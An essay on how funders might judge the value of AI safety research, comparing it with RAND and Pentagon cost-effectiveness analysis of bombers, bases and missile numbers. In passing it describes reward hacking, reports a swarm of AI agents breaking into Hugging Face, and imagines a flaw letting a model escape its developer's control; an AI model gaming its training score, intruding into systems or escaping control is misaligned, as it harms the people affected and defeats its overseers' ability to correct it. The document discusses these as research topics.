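# Measuring the Value of AI Safety Research: Lessons from Defense Systems Analysis

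## AI safety funders and the defense precedent

AI safety research aims to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and evaluation work, which builds and runs tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave. Philanthropies, AI companies and governments pay for this research. The philanthropies alone expect to give between $1 billion and $2 billion in 2026, and they have no agreed way to tell what the money achieves.

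From the late 1940s, the US defense establishment similarly had to choose among expensive weapons and research programs whose worth could be known only in a war. Its analysts left a long record of methods, successes and mistakes.

### What the money buys

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. A typical problem is reward hacking. Developers train a model by scoring what it does, but the score is never a perfect measure of the job, so the model can learn to earn the score without doing the job. Researchers might study when this starts, how it changes as models grow more capable, and whether early signs can predict it before it becomes severe. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), a call for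 proposals from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes all of these among its open questions, along with a stranger effect in which training a model on one narrow harmful task makes it misbehave broadly. The hope is that answers will lead to training methods that avoid such failures.

Evaluation work produces measurements. When a company releases a model that anyone can download and modify, testers can retrain it as an attacker would to see whether a dangerous skill is absent or only suppressed. Other evaluators build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, or investigate incidents. After a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer hub Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, as one of two outside groups to analyze the breach, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy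 boom*.

Test results and training methods protect people only if others act on them. A test result helps if it leads a developer to delay a release or a regulator to intervene, and a training method helps if the companies that build the strongest models adopt it. The research a funder pays for is therefore several steps removed from the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Who pays, and how much

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has drawn most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient gave a little over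 $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* by its chief executive, Berger (2026), so about a third went to AI safety. In 2026, AI safety is on course to receive about half of a $2 billion total.

Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the aim is to speed up progress toward alignment that people can be confident in, "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard."

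Manifund, a platform where researchers publicly post funding proposals, keeps a running list of the other funders. The table lists the nine largest of the thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of November 1.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expects to give in 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Foundation and adviser to donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
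| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Adviser to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pooled fund, UK and Sweden |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grant rounds for two wealthy donors |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Shared grant rounds for several donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Pooled fund for urgent gaps |
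| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Science foundation |

Including the four smaller funders, the 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion. This is probably too high, because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and some rows cover more than AI safety research. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation's program covers the safety of AI models themselves, cybersecurity, defenses against engineered pandemics, and the effects of AI on young people. Only the first is AI safety research in the sense used here. Manifund also describes many of the entries as best guesses. Even past figures are uncertain, since Manifund lists $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 by adding up two of Coefficient's funds, while Coefficient's own count is $351 million.

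AI companies also pay for outside research, on a smaller scale. OpenAI put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, a British grant program, according to its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Thinking Machines offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power it values at $250 million over five years. The companies may spend more than all of this on their internal safety work. Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, calls the resources "substantial" but gives no figure.

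Government grants are modest by comparison. The Alignment Project, set up by the UK's institute, has £27 million from the government and its partners and has chosen its first 60 projects. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

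Much more money may be coming. Berger told Smith that new AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion dollars a year" to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure comes from a simple model that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published in May 2026. Ransohoff estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets, and assumed that the owners would spend 10% of those assets a year. That gives $37 billion a year for all causes, from malaria to animal welfare, and AI safety would get an unknown share. If the owners spent 5%, roughly the minimum that US law sets for private foundations, the total would be $18.5 billion.

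Part of the condition has now been met. Anthropic listed on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made its seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares worth $112 billion, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. All of this wealth rises and falls with the value of AI companies, as Stan (2026) stressed in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

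Recorded past grants are small compared with these sums. Trace, a public database built by the Manifund team, lists more than 4,500 AI safety grants since 2003, worth about $2.8 billion. Funders expect giving in 2026 alone to be about two thirds of that total. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels that sort grants by cause, and that the totals for funders who do not report their donations are guesses. Trace also doesn't record what the research achieved.

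### Why the returns are hard to see

The harm that worries funders most has not happened. Berger describes the original case for the field as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and a low probability makes success hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that research cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 95% with the research and 90% without it. A funder would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the research had reduced the risk. Researchers can count smaller incidents, like the Hugging Face breach, but nobody knows how closely their frequency tracks the risk of a catastrophe.

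Benefits also come late, often after the funder has had to decide on the next grant. In August 2023, four people with budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. The group grew and later merged with Resolution, so it shares in the $160 million grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* presents this as a success of its program, and it may well be one. But the visible result after three years is a larger grant, which is evidence that another funder thinks highly of the team but doesn't show that AI systems are safer. Manifund also chose this example in hindsight from several years of grants.

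Funders who wait for better evidence may get less done with their money. Coefficient Giving expects that AI powerful enough to transform society could arrive within a few years, and argues that a dollar today does more than a dollar in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. If that is right, a funder has to commit most of the money before any results are in.

Credit is also hard to divide when several funders support the same work. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. If FAR.AI finds a way to make models more reliable, each of the three could fairly say that its money helped, but if each counts the whole discovery as its own return, the discovery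 will be counted three times. The discovery would also build on earlier papers that other funders paid for, and its benefits would depend on a developer that pays engineers to apply it.

### Four terms and an example

Cost-effectiveness analysis ranks options by the effect each produces per dollar, or by the cost of reaching a fixed effect. The marginal return is the extra benefit from the next dollar spent, not the average benefit per dollar. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. A proxy is a measurable substitute for a goal that nobody can measure directly.

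An imaginary team looks for dangerous flaws in AI models before release. It finds 10 flaws with a first grant of $1 million and 4 more with a second $1 million, for a total of 14 flaws at about $143,000 each. A rival team would find 6 flaws with its first $1 million, at about $167,000 each, so the first team looks like the better buy on average cost.

But a funder who has already given the first team $1 million, and has $1 million left, should compare marginal returns. The first team would find 4 more flaws with that money and the rival would find 6, so the rival is the better choice. Now suppose the developer's own staff would have caught 5 of the rival's 6 anyway, but none of the first team's 4. The counterfactual impact of the last million is then 4 flaws at the first team and 1 at the rival, which makes the first team the better choice again.

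The results here are measured in flaws, a proxy for the actual goal of reducing harm. One flaw that lets a model escape its developer's control could do more harm than all the others combined. A real funder would know the $1 million figure but would have to guess most of the others, especially what the developer's staff would have found on their own.

### Systems analysis, from RAND to the Pentagon

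RAND began in the mid-1940s as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts 2017) describes its early task as advising the new Air Force on which weapons and techniques to prefer for intercontinental air war in the nuclear age. RAND's staff developed systems analysis, a method of comparing whole military options by cost and effect under uncertainty. An analysis of a bomber, for example, would include its bases, tankers and crews, and the defenses it would have to get through. An early example of the method was a huge study of strategic bombing that Edwin Paxson's team finished in 1950. RAND's economists, under Charles Hitch, saw flaws in how such studies chose the best option, and came to call this the criterion problem. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense,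 made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller. Another RAND economist, Alain Enthoven, built up a systems analysis staff there, and the method first used to advise the Air Force was now used to choose among options from all the services.

These analysts faced many of the same problems as AI safety funders do now. Deterrence has no market price, so they could not value a bomber force by what buyers would pay for it. The only full test of the force was the nuclear war it existed to prevent. A peaceful year could mean that deterrence had worked or that the enemy had never planned to attack. New weapons took years to design and build, so the analysts had to judge them against enemy forces that did not exist yet.

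The analogy between defense procurement and AI safety funding is weak when it comes to what the money buys. A bomber has a specification. Engineers can estimate its range, payload and price before anyone orders it, and pilots can check the range and payload on a test flight, though the price may rise later. An analyst can therefore fix a task, such as destroying a given set of targets, and ask which force does it most cheaply. Research has no such specification. Resolution's grant would count as well spent if its researchers made alignment work, but also if they showed why it is so hard. Systems analysis depends on comparing cost with effect, and while the cost of a research grant is known, its effect is unknown in both kind and size.

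Defense analysts could also learn from the Second World War, which left figures for ships sunk, bombs dropped and aircraft lost. Watts shows that historians still disagree about what some of those figures mean, but AI safety researchers have no comparable figures for the harms they fear most. The pace was also different. Paxson's study took several years, while Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

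Besides buying weapons, the Pentagon paid for research whose results nobody could specify in advance, and later tried to work out what it had got for the money. That part of the defense record resembles AI safety more closely than the bomber studies do.

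## Choosing what to count

Before an analyst can rank bombers or research grants, someone has to choose a criterion for judging which option is better. RAND learned how much this choice matters from the strategic bombing study that Edwin Paxson's team finished in March 1950. The Air Force rejected the study's recommendation, and RAND's economists spent the next decade working out what had gone wrong.

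### The bombing study of 1950

The study grew out of an idea from the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had run a wartime panel on applied mathematics. In 1946 Weaver outlined a science of warfare in which analysts would calculate a weapon's "military worth", meaning its return minus its cost. Paxson, who had worked for the panel, tried to calculate this for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. As Watts recounts, the team wrote equations for the shape, weight and engines of the aircraft, for duels with Soviet fighters, and for the aiming errors of crews under stress. Each solution exposed new complications, and some results were badly wrong. In one position the model gave a fighter a 60% chance of shooting down a bomber, while the figure in the Second World War had been about 2%.

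With a deadline approaching, Paxson narrowed the problem to finding which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in a single opening strike. He assumed the Air Force would have a fixed budget to buy and run a bomber force for four years, and a fixed amount of fissile material (uranium or plutonium) for its bombs. The team compared at least 400,000 combinations by damage for the fixed budget, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per crew lost. The newest target data American planners had at the time were German aerial photographs from 1942 and 1943.

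The study recommended turboprops, planes whose turbine engines drive propellers, over the jets the Air Force wanted. The turboprops were cheap, had good range, and performed just well enough to reach the main Soviet industries once. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, adds that many of them would have carried no atomic bomb and served as decoys to overwhelm the Soviet defenses.

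The decoys resulted partly from Paxson's treating a short-run shortage of fissile material as permanent, as the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in a memo that same year. With fissile material fixed, extra money couldn't buy more bombs, so in the model it went to planes that would draw Soviet fire. Over several years, though, a government can pay for more fissile material.

The Air Force objected most strongly to the treatment of the crews. Many of its commanders were former pilots, and Banzhaf writes that the study gave the crews' lives zero weight. This is true of the calculation that maximized damage for a fixed budget, which left out losses. The calculation of damage per crew lost did include them, and it favored a turboprop of about 170,000 pounds instead of 107,000. But Paxson's team had no way to combine the two results, so a general could not use the study to decide whether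 a plan that saved 50 crews was worth an extra $100 million.

The study also assumed that the war would end after a single strike, so it gave no value to bombers that came home. General George Kenney's staff at the Air University, the Air Force's school for officers, argued that a study with several strikes would probably favor jets, since the survivors could fly again. The study also kept the bombers at North American bases, although the actual war plans had them refueling at bases overseas. And it ignored other uses for the bombers, such as a limited strike to persuade Moscow to halt an invasion of Europe.

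Kenney's staff also found that the result depended on the size of the budget, and that jets would be the more efficient choice with a larger one. The defense budget grew within months. President Truman had proposed to hold defense spending to $14.3 billion in fiscal 1950. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Defense Department's budget authority rose to over $47 billion for fiscal 1951 and over $60 billion for fiscal 1952.

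Watts concludes that the Air Force was right to refuse, partly because the B-52, the jet it chose for long-range missions, is still flying. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show how a larger fleet of turboprops would have done in the 1950s. The B-52's long career does show that a capable aircraft can be adapted to jobs nobody foresaw, a real benefit that Paxson's measures missed. The Air Force also had its own reasons to dislike Paxson's answer, since it had ordered its first jet bombers in 1948. The objections about repeated strikes and overseas bases are stronger, because anyone could have checked them in 1950.

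The Air Force kept the method even though it rejected the result. It was competing with the Navy for money and missions, and many airmen saw that an analysis that looked scientifically rigorous could help. Alchian and Kessel, who worked at RAND, warned in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* (1954) that such studies could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the conditions of their use changed.

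### The air defense study of 1948

RAND had already produced a very different study. The Air Force had asked how to defend the United States against bombers carrying atomic weapons, and whether the country could afford it. A team under the aeronautical engineer James Lipp answered in ten pages, the first half of which covered assumptions about policy. The team assumed that a central purpose of the United States was to prevent a major war, and that American laws and traditions ruled out a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, so the Soviets would almost certainly strike first.

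Lipp's team then considered what a defense would have to achieve. One bomb could destroy a city, so a defense that stopped 90% of the bombers would still allow a catastrophe. Counting bombers shot down per dollar would have obscured this. The team judged a fully effective defense "difficult or even impossible" in the 1950s and recommended no system. It suggested that a first-class intelligence service would buy more protection than any defense it could think of for the same money, and that the country would have to rely mainly on deterrence.

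Watts considers these criteria sensible because they started from what the country was trying to do, but the historian David Jardini found the study as bogged down in complexity as Paxson's. Lipp's team had an easier task in one respect, since it never had to pick a system. The government did, and by mid-1957 it had deployed 58 battalions of anti-aircraft missiles and 69 squadrons of interceptors. A funder with a budget to spend also has to choose.

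### What RAND's economists concluded

In January 1951 six RAND economists, including Hirshleifer and Charles Hitch, described the criterion problem in a memo called *What Is the Best System?* Ideally, they wrote, an analyst would have a function that gave the total value to society of every possible outcome, but nobody had such a function or knew how to derive one. Analysts would have to use partial measures of the objective, such as targets destroyed, and of the cost, such as dollars, and choose measures that were at least consistent with the missing function.

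The economists showed why physical ratios like damage per pound of aircraft usually fail this test. Doubling one input while the others stay the same rarely doubles the output, so the best ratio often comes at an inefficient scale. Such a ratio also counts only one of several scarce inputs, so a force that uses fewer pounds of aircraft may waste crews, fuel and money. Switching to a different ratio often changes which system looks best.

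Defense analysts suggested a practical way to weigh goods that share no common unit, such as lives and dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three plans would destroy the same targets. Plan A costs $1 billion and loses 300 lives, plan B costs $1.2 billion and loses 200, and plan C costs $1.3 billion and loses 250. Plan C is more expensive than plan B and loses more lives, so the analyst drops it and the commander chooses between A and B. A commander who picks B is willing to pay at least $200 million to save 100 lives, or $2 million each, and analysts can use that figure when they design the next system. Later, Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, preferred to show only the trade-off and thought no general figure for the value of a life was valid.

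Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that most analysts adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind, and argued that careful calculation with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, a lecture based on that paper, defined sub-optimization as choosing among a narrow set of options at a level below the top of an organization. Everyone does this, because no head office can compare every purchase with every other. But a department can do better by its own test while the organization does worse. A foreman who tries to minimize rejected parts may slow production until the firm loses money. Governments are more vulnerable to this than firms because they have no profit figure to reveal the mistake. McKean's examples were an office that judges itself by licenses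 granted per dollar and one that counts letters per typist.

Some of the damage comes from leaving out effects on other departments. A delivery department might raise the factory's costs by choosing the cheapest way to ship parts. McKean also argued that the cost of a resource is whatever else it could have done. Trucks that a firm already owns are not free if another department needs them. For the firm or the government as a whole, the right test is usually gains minus costs, not the ratio of gains to costs.

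### How a ratio picks the wrong option

In an example Watts quotes, McKean later showed how ratios can mislead. An old bombing system, already on hand, would destroy 10 targets and cost $1 billion. A new one would destroy 200 and cost $50 billion. The new system destroys only 4 targets per billion dollars, so an analyst who maximizes targets per dollar will choose the old one. McKean wrote that the resulting force "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively."

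The ratio in the example misleads only if buying more copies of the old system wouldn't destroy proportionally more targets, an assumption McKean leaves unstated. If the Air Force could buy 50 copies, and each destroyed another 10 targets, it would destroy 500 targets for $50 billion, and choosing by the ratio would have been right. Suppose instead that the old system can reach only lightly defended targets, and there are 40 of those.

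Fixing either the budget or the required effect corrects the mistake. With a budget of $50 billion, the choice is between 40 targets and 200. With a required effect of 150 targets, the old system is ruled out because it can't achieve that at any price. In both cases the analyst compares forces that could replace each other, and an option gains no advantage from being small.

Someone still has to choose the level of gain or cost to hold fixed, and that choice can determine which system looks better. If the threat of losing 10 targets were enough to deter an enemy, the old system would be the better buy. Hitch and McKean list setting the wrong size of gain or cost as a common error, right after ignoring size altogether. Paxson's main calculation fixed the budget, so it avoided the simplest form of the ratio fallacy. It failed because it set the budget too low, held the supply of fissile material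 fixed, and used damage from one strike, which was a poor measure of what the Air Force was for.

### Whether a general method exists

James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became secretary of defense, doubted that better technique would ever remove judgment from such choices. For higher-order problems, such as how to deter a war, he wrote in 1967 that "the irreducibly subjective element in such measures will remain substantial." An analyst can count the targets a force would destroy, but has to judge how many it must threaten to deter an enemy, because that depends on what the enemy's leaders fear.

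Watts makes the broader claim that no general method exists for choosing criteria. He supports it with a series of cases in which different criteria mattered. For example, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith judged the Allied bombing of Germany a failure, mainly because German war production took so long to fall. Watts answers that the bombing also drew about a third of Germany's war effort into air defense, and that it succeeded if judged by control of the air. By D-Day it had caused the German air force to lose so many experienced pilots that it could barely fly 100 sorties over northern France, against more than 14,700 by the Allies.

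Watts admits that the cases are not a random sample, but argues that a few cases with very different criteria are enough to rule out a universal solution. That is a good argument against a universal criterion, because one counterexample is enough however it was found, but a poor one against a universal method. A method could give different criteria for different problems, just as one set of tax rules gives different bills to different people. To show that no such method exists, Watts would need evidence that people had looked hard for one and failed. The collapse of Weaver's program at RAND is some evidence of this, but an author who picks the cases can always find failures. Several of the cases also concern why one side won a war, which is a different question from what to buy for the next one.

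Hitch (1956) argued in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* that analysts had no theory for finding the best criterion, but often knew enough to tell a good one from a very bad one. His example was a proposal to judge the escorts around a convoy by the probability that they would keep enemy submarines out. By that test, the best plan is to keep every ship in harbor. An analyst could rule that out, but the test would then favor crowding all the escorts around a few convoys, and too little shipping would cross the Atlantic. Hitch advised analysts to be suspicious of any criterion that needs one constraint after another to prevent absurd answers, and to go back to the higher-level goal, in this case getting ships across the ocean.

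RAND's record supports Hitch. By 1954, without a general theory, its analysts had chosen much better criteria for a study of air bases.

### Four criteria for AI safety research

Funders of AI safety research could judge a grant by how much it reduces the probability of a catastrophe, how much time it gains, what research it produces, or whether AI developers adopt the results.

| Criterion | What it captures | What it omits | Can a funder observe it? |
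|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the probability of catastrophe | The harm that worries funders most | Smaller harms, and how bad the catastrophe would be | No; it can only ask for estimates |
| Time gained | Whether results arrive before developers need them | What people do with the time | Partly; it sees when a result arrived, but not when it would have arrived anyway |
| Research output | Whether the researchers did the work | Whether the work is right, and whether anyone uses it | Yes, often within a year or two |
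| Adoption by developers | Whether research reaches the systems that could do harm | Whether the method works, and research meant for regulators | Partly; companies don't disclose everything they use |

The probability of catastrophe comes closest to what many funders care about, but it has the same defect as the function RAND's economists wished for. Suppose one adviser thinks a $10 million grant would cut the probability by 0.01 percentage points, and another thinks 0.001. The grant is ten times as good a buy on the first estimate, and no test available today could show which adviser is right. A funder can still use this criterion as Hitch used the flow of shipping, to check whether a more measurable goal makes sense.

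Research can gain time by bringing a safety method forward or by giving a developer a reason to hold back a dangerous model. Suppose a grant produces a method in January that another team would have found in July. The six months are worth a great deal if a developer needs the method in March, but very little if nobody needs it until the following year. Delaying a model also has side effects of the kind McKean warned about. If a careful developer waits six months and a careless one takes the lead, the delay counts as a gain under this criterion even though the risk may have gone up.

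Research output is the easiest to count. A funder can add up papers, software or benchmarks, or it can count years of researchers' time and adjust for quality, as the models built for the Center for AI Safety do. But of the four, this measure is also the closest to McKean's letters per typist. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety result, but it also makes the model easier to sell, which may speed up the development that worries the funder. A count of working methods would also leave out a finding that a popular approach can't work, though that finding could save other researchers years.

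Output per dollar can also leave out what other projects lose. If a grant hires an experienced researcher away from another safety project, the field loses whatever that project would have found. Experienced researchers are a little like the fissile material in Paxson's study. A funder choosing this month's grants must treat their number as fixed, but a funder planning for the next five years can pay to train more. A long-term funder who overlooks this may spend the extra money on things that are easy to buy but add little, as happened in Paxson's model.

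Counting how often developers adopt a safety method measures harm reduction more directly than counting papers. But developers may adopt a method because it is cheap or improves the product, and a weak safety test can do damage if it makes a company confident enough to release a dangerous model. Counting adoption also misses some valuable research, such as a result that persuades a company to abandon a design. For evaluation research, it may be better to count the release decisions that a test changed, although companies don't always explain those decisions.

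Hitch's harbor example suggests a quick way to check each criterion by imagining a funder who pursued it and ignored everything else. A funder who maximized output could pay for a thousand trivial papers. One who maximized adoption could pay for tools that developers were about to install anyway, and one who maximized delay would support any halt to AI development, whatever its other effects. Reducing the probability of catastrophe does best on this check, though a funder who pursued only that would ignore every smaller harm, and it is the one criterion that nobody can observe.

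It makes sense to keep several measures separate, as RAND's economists did with lives and dollars. Suppose three grants cost the same. The first would make a method available to one developer six months sooner, the second would make a similar method available to three developers three months sooner, and the third would gain two months for one developer. The funder can reject the third without putting a value on months or developers. Choosing between the other two takes judgment about how the risk is spread among companies, which the funder can write down and revisit later.

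The ratio fallacy does not always apply to funders. The Air Force could choose only one of McKean's two bombing systems, but a funder can usually pay for a small project and spend the rest of its money elsewhere. For small, independent grants, it is fine to start with the one that offers the best result per dollar and work down the list until the money runs out.

Ranking projects by risk reduction per dollar fails when a project needs a minimum scale. A funder might have $20 million and a program that needs all of it and would cut some risk by 40 percentage points. Ten small projects, costing $100,000 each, would each cut the same risk by 1 point. The small projects achieve 10 points per million dollars and the large program only 2, so the funder pays for the small ones first. That leaves $19 million, which is too little for the program. If nothing else is worth funding, the risk falls by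 10 points instead of 40. The funder would have avoided this by comparing whole $20 million portfolios.

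## Comparing weapons by cost and effect

### The air base study

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to build overseas bases for its nuclear bombers. Congress had authorized $3.5 billion for air bases in fiscal 1952, including $1.5 billion for bomber bases abroad. Albert Wohlstetter, the consultant given the job, nearly turned it down because he found it dull, Watts writes. He changed his mind when he saw that overseas bases would become easier to attack as Soviet forces grew.

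Wohlstetter recruited two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) took the Air Force's plans for its bombers as given and examined how the whole force should operate. About 1,600 B-47s made up most of the force. They could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling, but their American bases were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force planned to keep the bombers at home in peacetime and move them to about 70 overseas bases once a war began.

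The team compared this kind of plan with three others. In one, bombers would operate from intermediate bases, farther from the Soviet border. In the other two, they would be based in the United States and refuel either from tanker aircraft or during brief landings overseas.

Judged by distance alone, bases close to the targets were better. Using tankers to extend a B-47's radius to 3,600 miles cost three times as much as the unrefueled system, and extending it to 5,200 miles cost ten times as much. Refueling on the ground was far cheaper. A refueling base added about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, not counting the cost of defending the base. In a summer campaign to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets, the air-refueled force cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refueled one. Overseas stops also let bombers approach from the south in darkness, which would force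 the Soviets to spread out their fighters.

The team then considered a Soviet first strike. Without adequate warning, 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers at their American bases. The loss fell below 20% if the crews had time to fly the planes away, but overseas they rarely would. Five sixths of the planned overseas operating bases were within 100 miles of the sea, and a few bombs could destroy most of the bombers there.

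Extra radar, interceptors and blast protection for the overseas bases would raise the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought by 30%, but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35%. Together, these percentages imply that the defenses would double the share of bombers that survived. An analyst would therefore favor the defenses only when measuring the cost per surviving bomber.

Even so, such defenses worked only if the Soviets had few bombs. If the Air Force built twice as many bases, the Soviets could respond with twice as many bombs. A refueling stop near Soviet territory kept a bomber on the ground for only two or three hours, so an attacker would probably hit an empty runway. The final comparison measured the cost of destroying the same Soviet industrial targets while the Soviets attacked the bomber force.

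| System | Light Soviet attack (30 bombs) | Heavy Soviet attack (120 bombs) |
|---|---|---|
| US bases, ground refueling overseas | Cheapest | Cheapest, with little change in cost |
| US bases, air refueling | Much more expensive | Much more expensive |
| Advanced overseas bases | Between the two | About as expensive as air refueling |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Worst of the four | Worst of the four |

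The intermediate bases combined the drawbacks of the alternatives, although they looked like a sensible compromise. They were far enough from the targets to need many tankers and still too exposed for the bombers to escape an attack.

Andrew Marshall, a RAND economist who later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, told Watts that Wohlstetter arrived at survival as the criterion only during the work. The team looked for a system that would still work well if the Soviets had more bombs than expected, rather than a perfect one. It compared the systems once with fixed targets and once with a fixed budget. The ground-refueled force ranked first both times, and its lead was larger with a fixed budget because the money saved on tankers bought extra bombers to overwhelm the Soviet defenses.

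After 92 briefings on the work, the Air Force adopted the recommendation. Edward Quade of RAND later credited the study with saving $1 billion in planned construction. The study may have made less difference than that, since Wohlstetter's team noted that the Air Force was already moving toward the system the team preferred.

### Budgeting by mission

The Pentagon's budget made comparisons like this one difficult. Each service prepared its own budget, sorted it by what the money bought, such as pay, equipment or construction, and looked mainly at the coming year. The Air Force paid for the Minuteman missile and the Navy for the Polaris submarine, although both were meant to deter a Soviet attack. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer who helped bring the services' nuclear strike plans together, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) that they even planned these strikes separately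 until late 1960.

As the Pentagon's comptroller, Hitch introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System in 1961. It grouped spending by mission across the services, so Minuteman, Polaris and the long-range bombers went into one program for strategic retaliation. In the planning stage, officials considered the threats and what the forces had to do. In programming, they chose forces and estimated what they would cost over the next five years. In budgeting, they turned the first year's estimates into a request to Congress.

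The longer view mattered because weapons often cost little at first. Suppose one missile costs $100 million in its first year and $2 billion over its life, while another costs $300 million in its first year but $1.5 billion over its life. A one-year budget favors the first missile, and by the time the larger bills arrive, the program has a factory, a contractor and supporters in Congress, which make it hard to cancel. The new system showed Secretary McNamara the later costs at the start. Enthoven's systems analysis staff then compared the options within each mission, and McNamara sent the president memoranda explaining his choices.

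Grouping by mission was easiest for nuclear forces, which had few uses. An aircraft carrier can bomb targets ashore, protect shipping or reassure an ally, and an analyst who assigns it to one mission will undervalue the others. Most forces with several uses ended up in a very large program called general purpose forces, where the comparisons were harder and the results less convincing.

### How many missiles were enough

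By the early 1960s, some Air Force leaders wanted as many as 3,000 Minuteman missiles. Enthoven's staff asked what the next missile would add. The force was meant to survive a Soviet attack and then do enough damage in return to deter any Soviet leader from starting a war, which McNamara called assured destruction. *How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971) gives the staff's estimates for different numbers of one-megaton warheads. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those estimates.

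| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Extra deaths per 100 more warheads | Extra industry per 100 more warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | | |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 15 million | 13 points |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 11 million | 2 points |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 5.5 million | 0.25 points |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% | 3.3 million | 0 |
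| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% | 1.8 million | 0 |

The returns fall because the first warheads hit the largest cities and later ones hit smaller towns. Doubling the number of delivered warheads from 400 to 800 destroys only one more percentage point of industry. Enthoven and Smith gave these falling returns as the main reason to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 41 Polaris submarines and about 500 bombers. More weapons would still have done more damage, but not enough to justify their cost.

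The figures include only warheads that reach their targets, so the United States had to buy more than the table shows. If 80% of the missiles survived a Soviet attack, 80% of those worked, and 80% of those got through the defenses, about half would arrive. The United States would then need about 780 warheads to deliver 400.

The flattening of the curve does not by itself determine how many warheads are enough. Destruction of industry levels off sharply after 200 warheads, but deaths keep rising, and the table does not show how many deaths are enough to deter. McNamara set the standard at killing 20% to 25% of the population and destroying half of industry, which 200 delivered warheads would achieve. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Enthoven and Smith's book quotes their description of this standard as a judgment that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Brookings'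 *How Much Was Enough?* lists other official answers from the period, including 232 warheads from Admiral Arleigh Burke in 1957 and 400 equivalent megatons from McNamara in 1964.

The differences between these estimates are small compared with the force the country built. In his 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence," McNamara counted more than 2,200 weapons on alert, although 400 delivered weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population. He admitted that the force was larger than the country needed because the Pentagon had prepared in 1961 for a faster Soviet buildup than the one that came. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), also traced the number of missiles to bargaining among the White House, the Air Force and Congress. The main decisions came before the table was finished, so the analysis probably helped McNamara defend a limit on missiles more than it helped him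 choose one. That was still useful to him, because he faced requests for three times as many.

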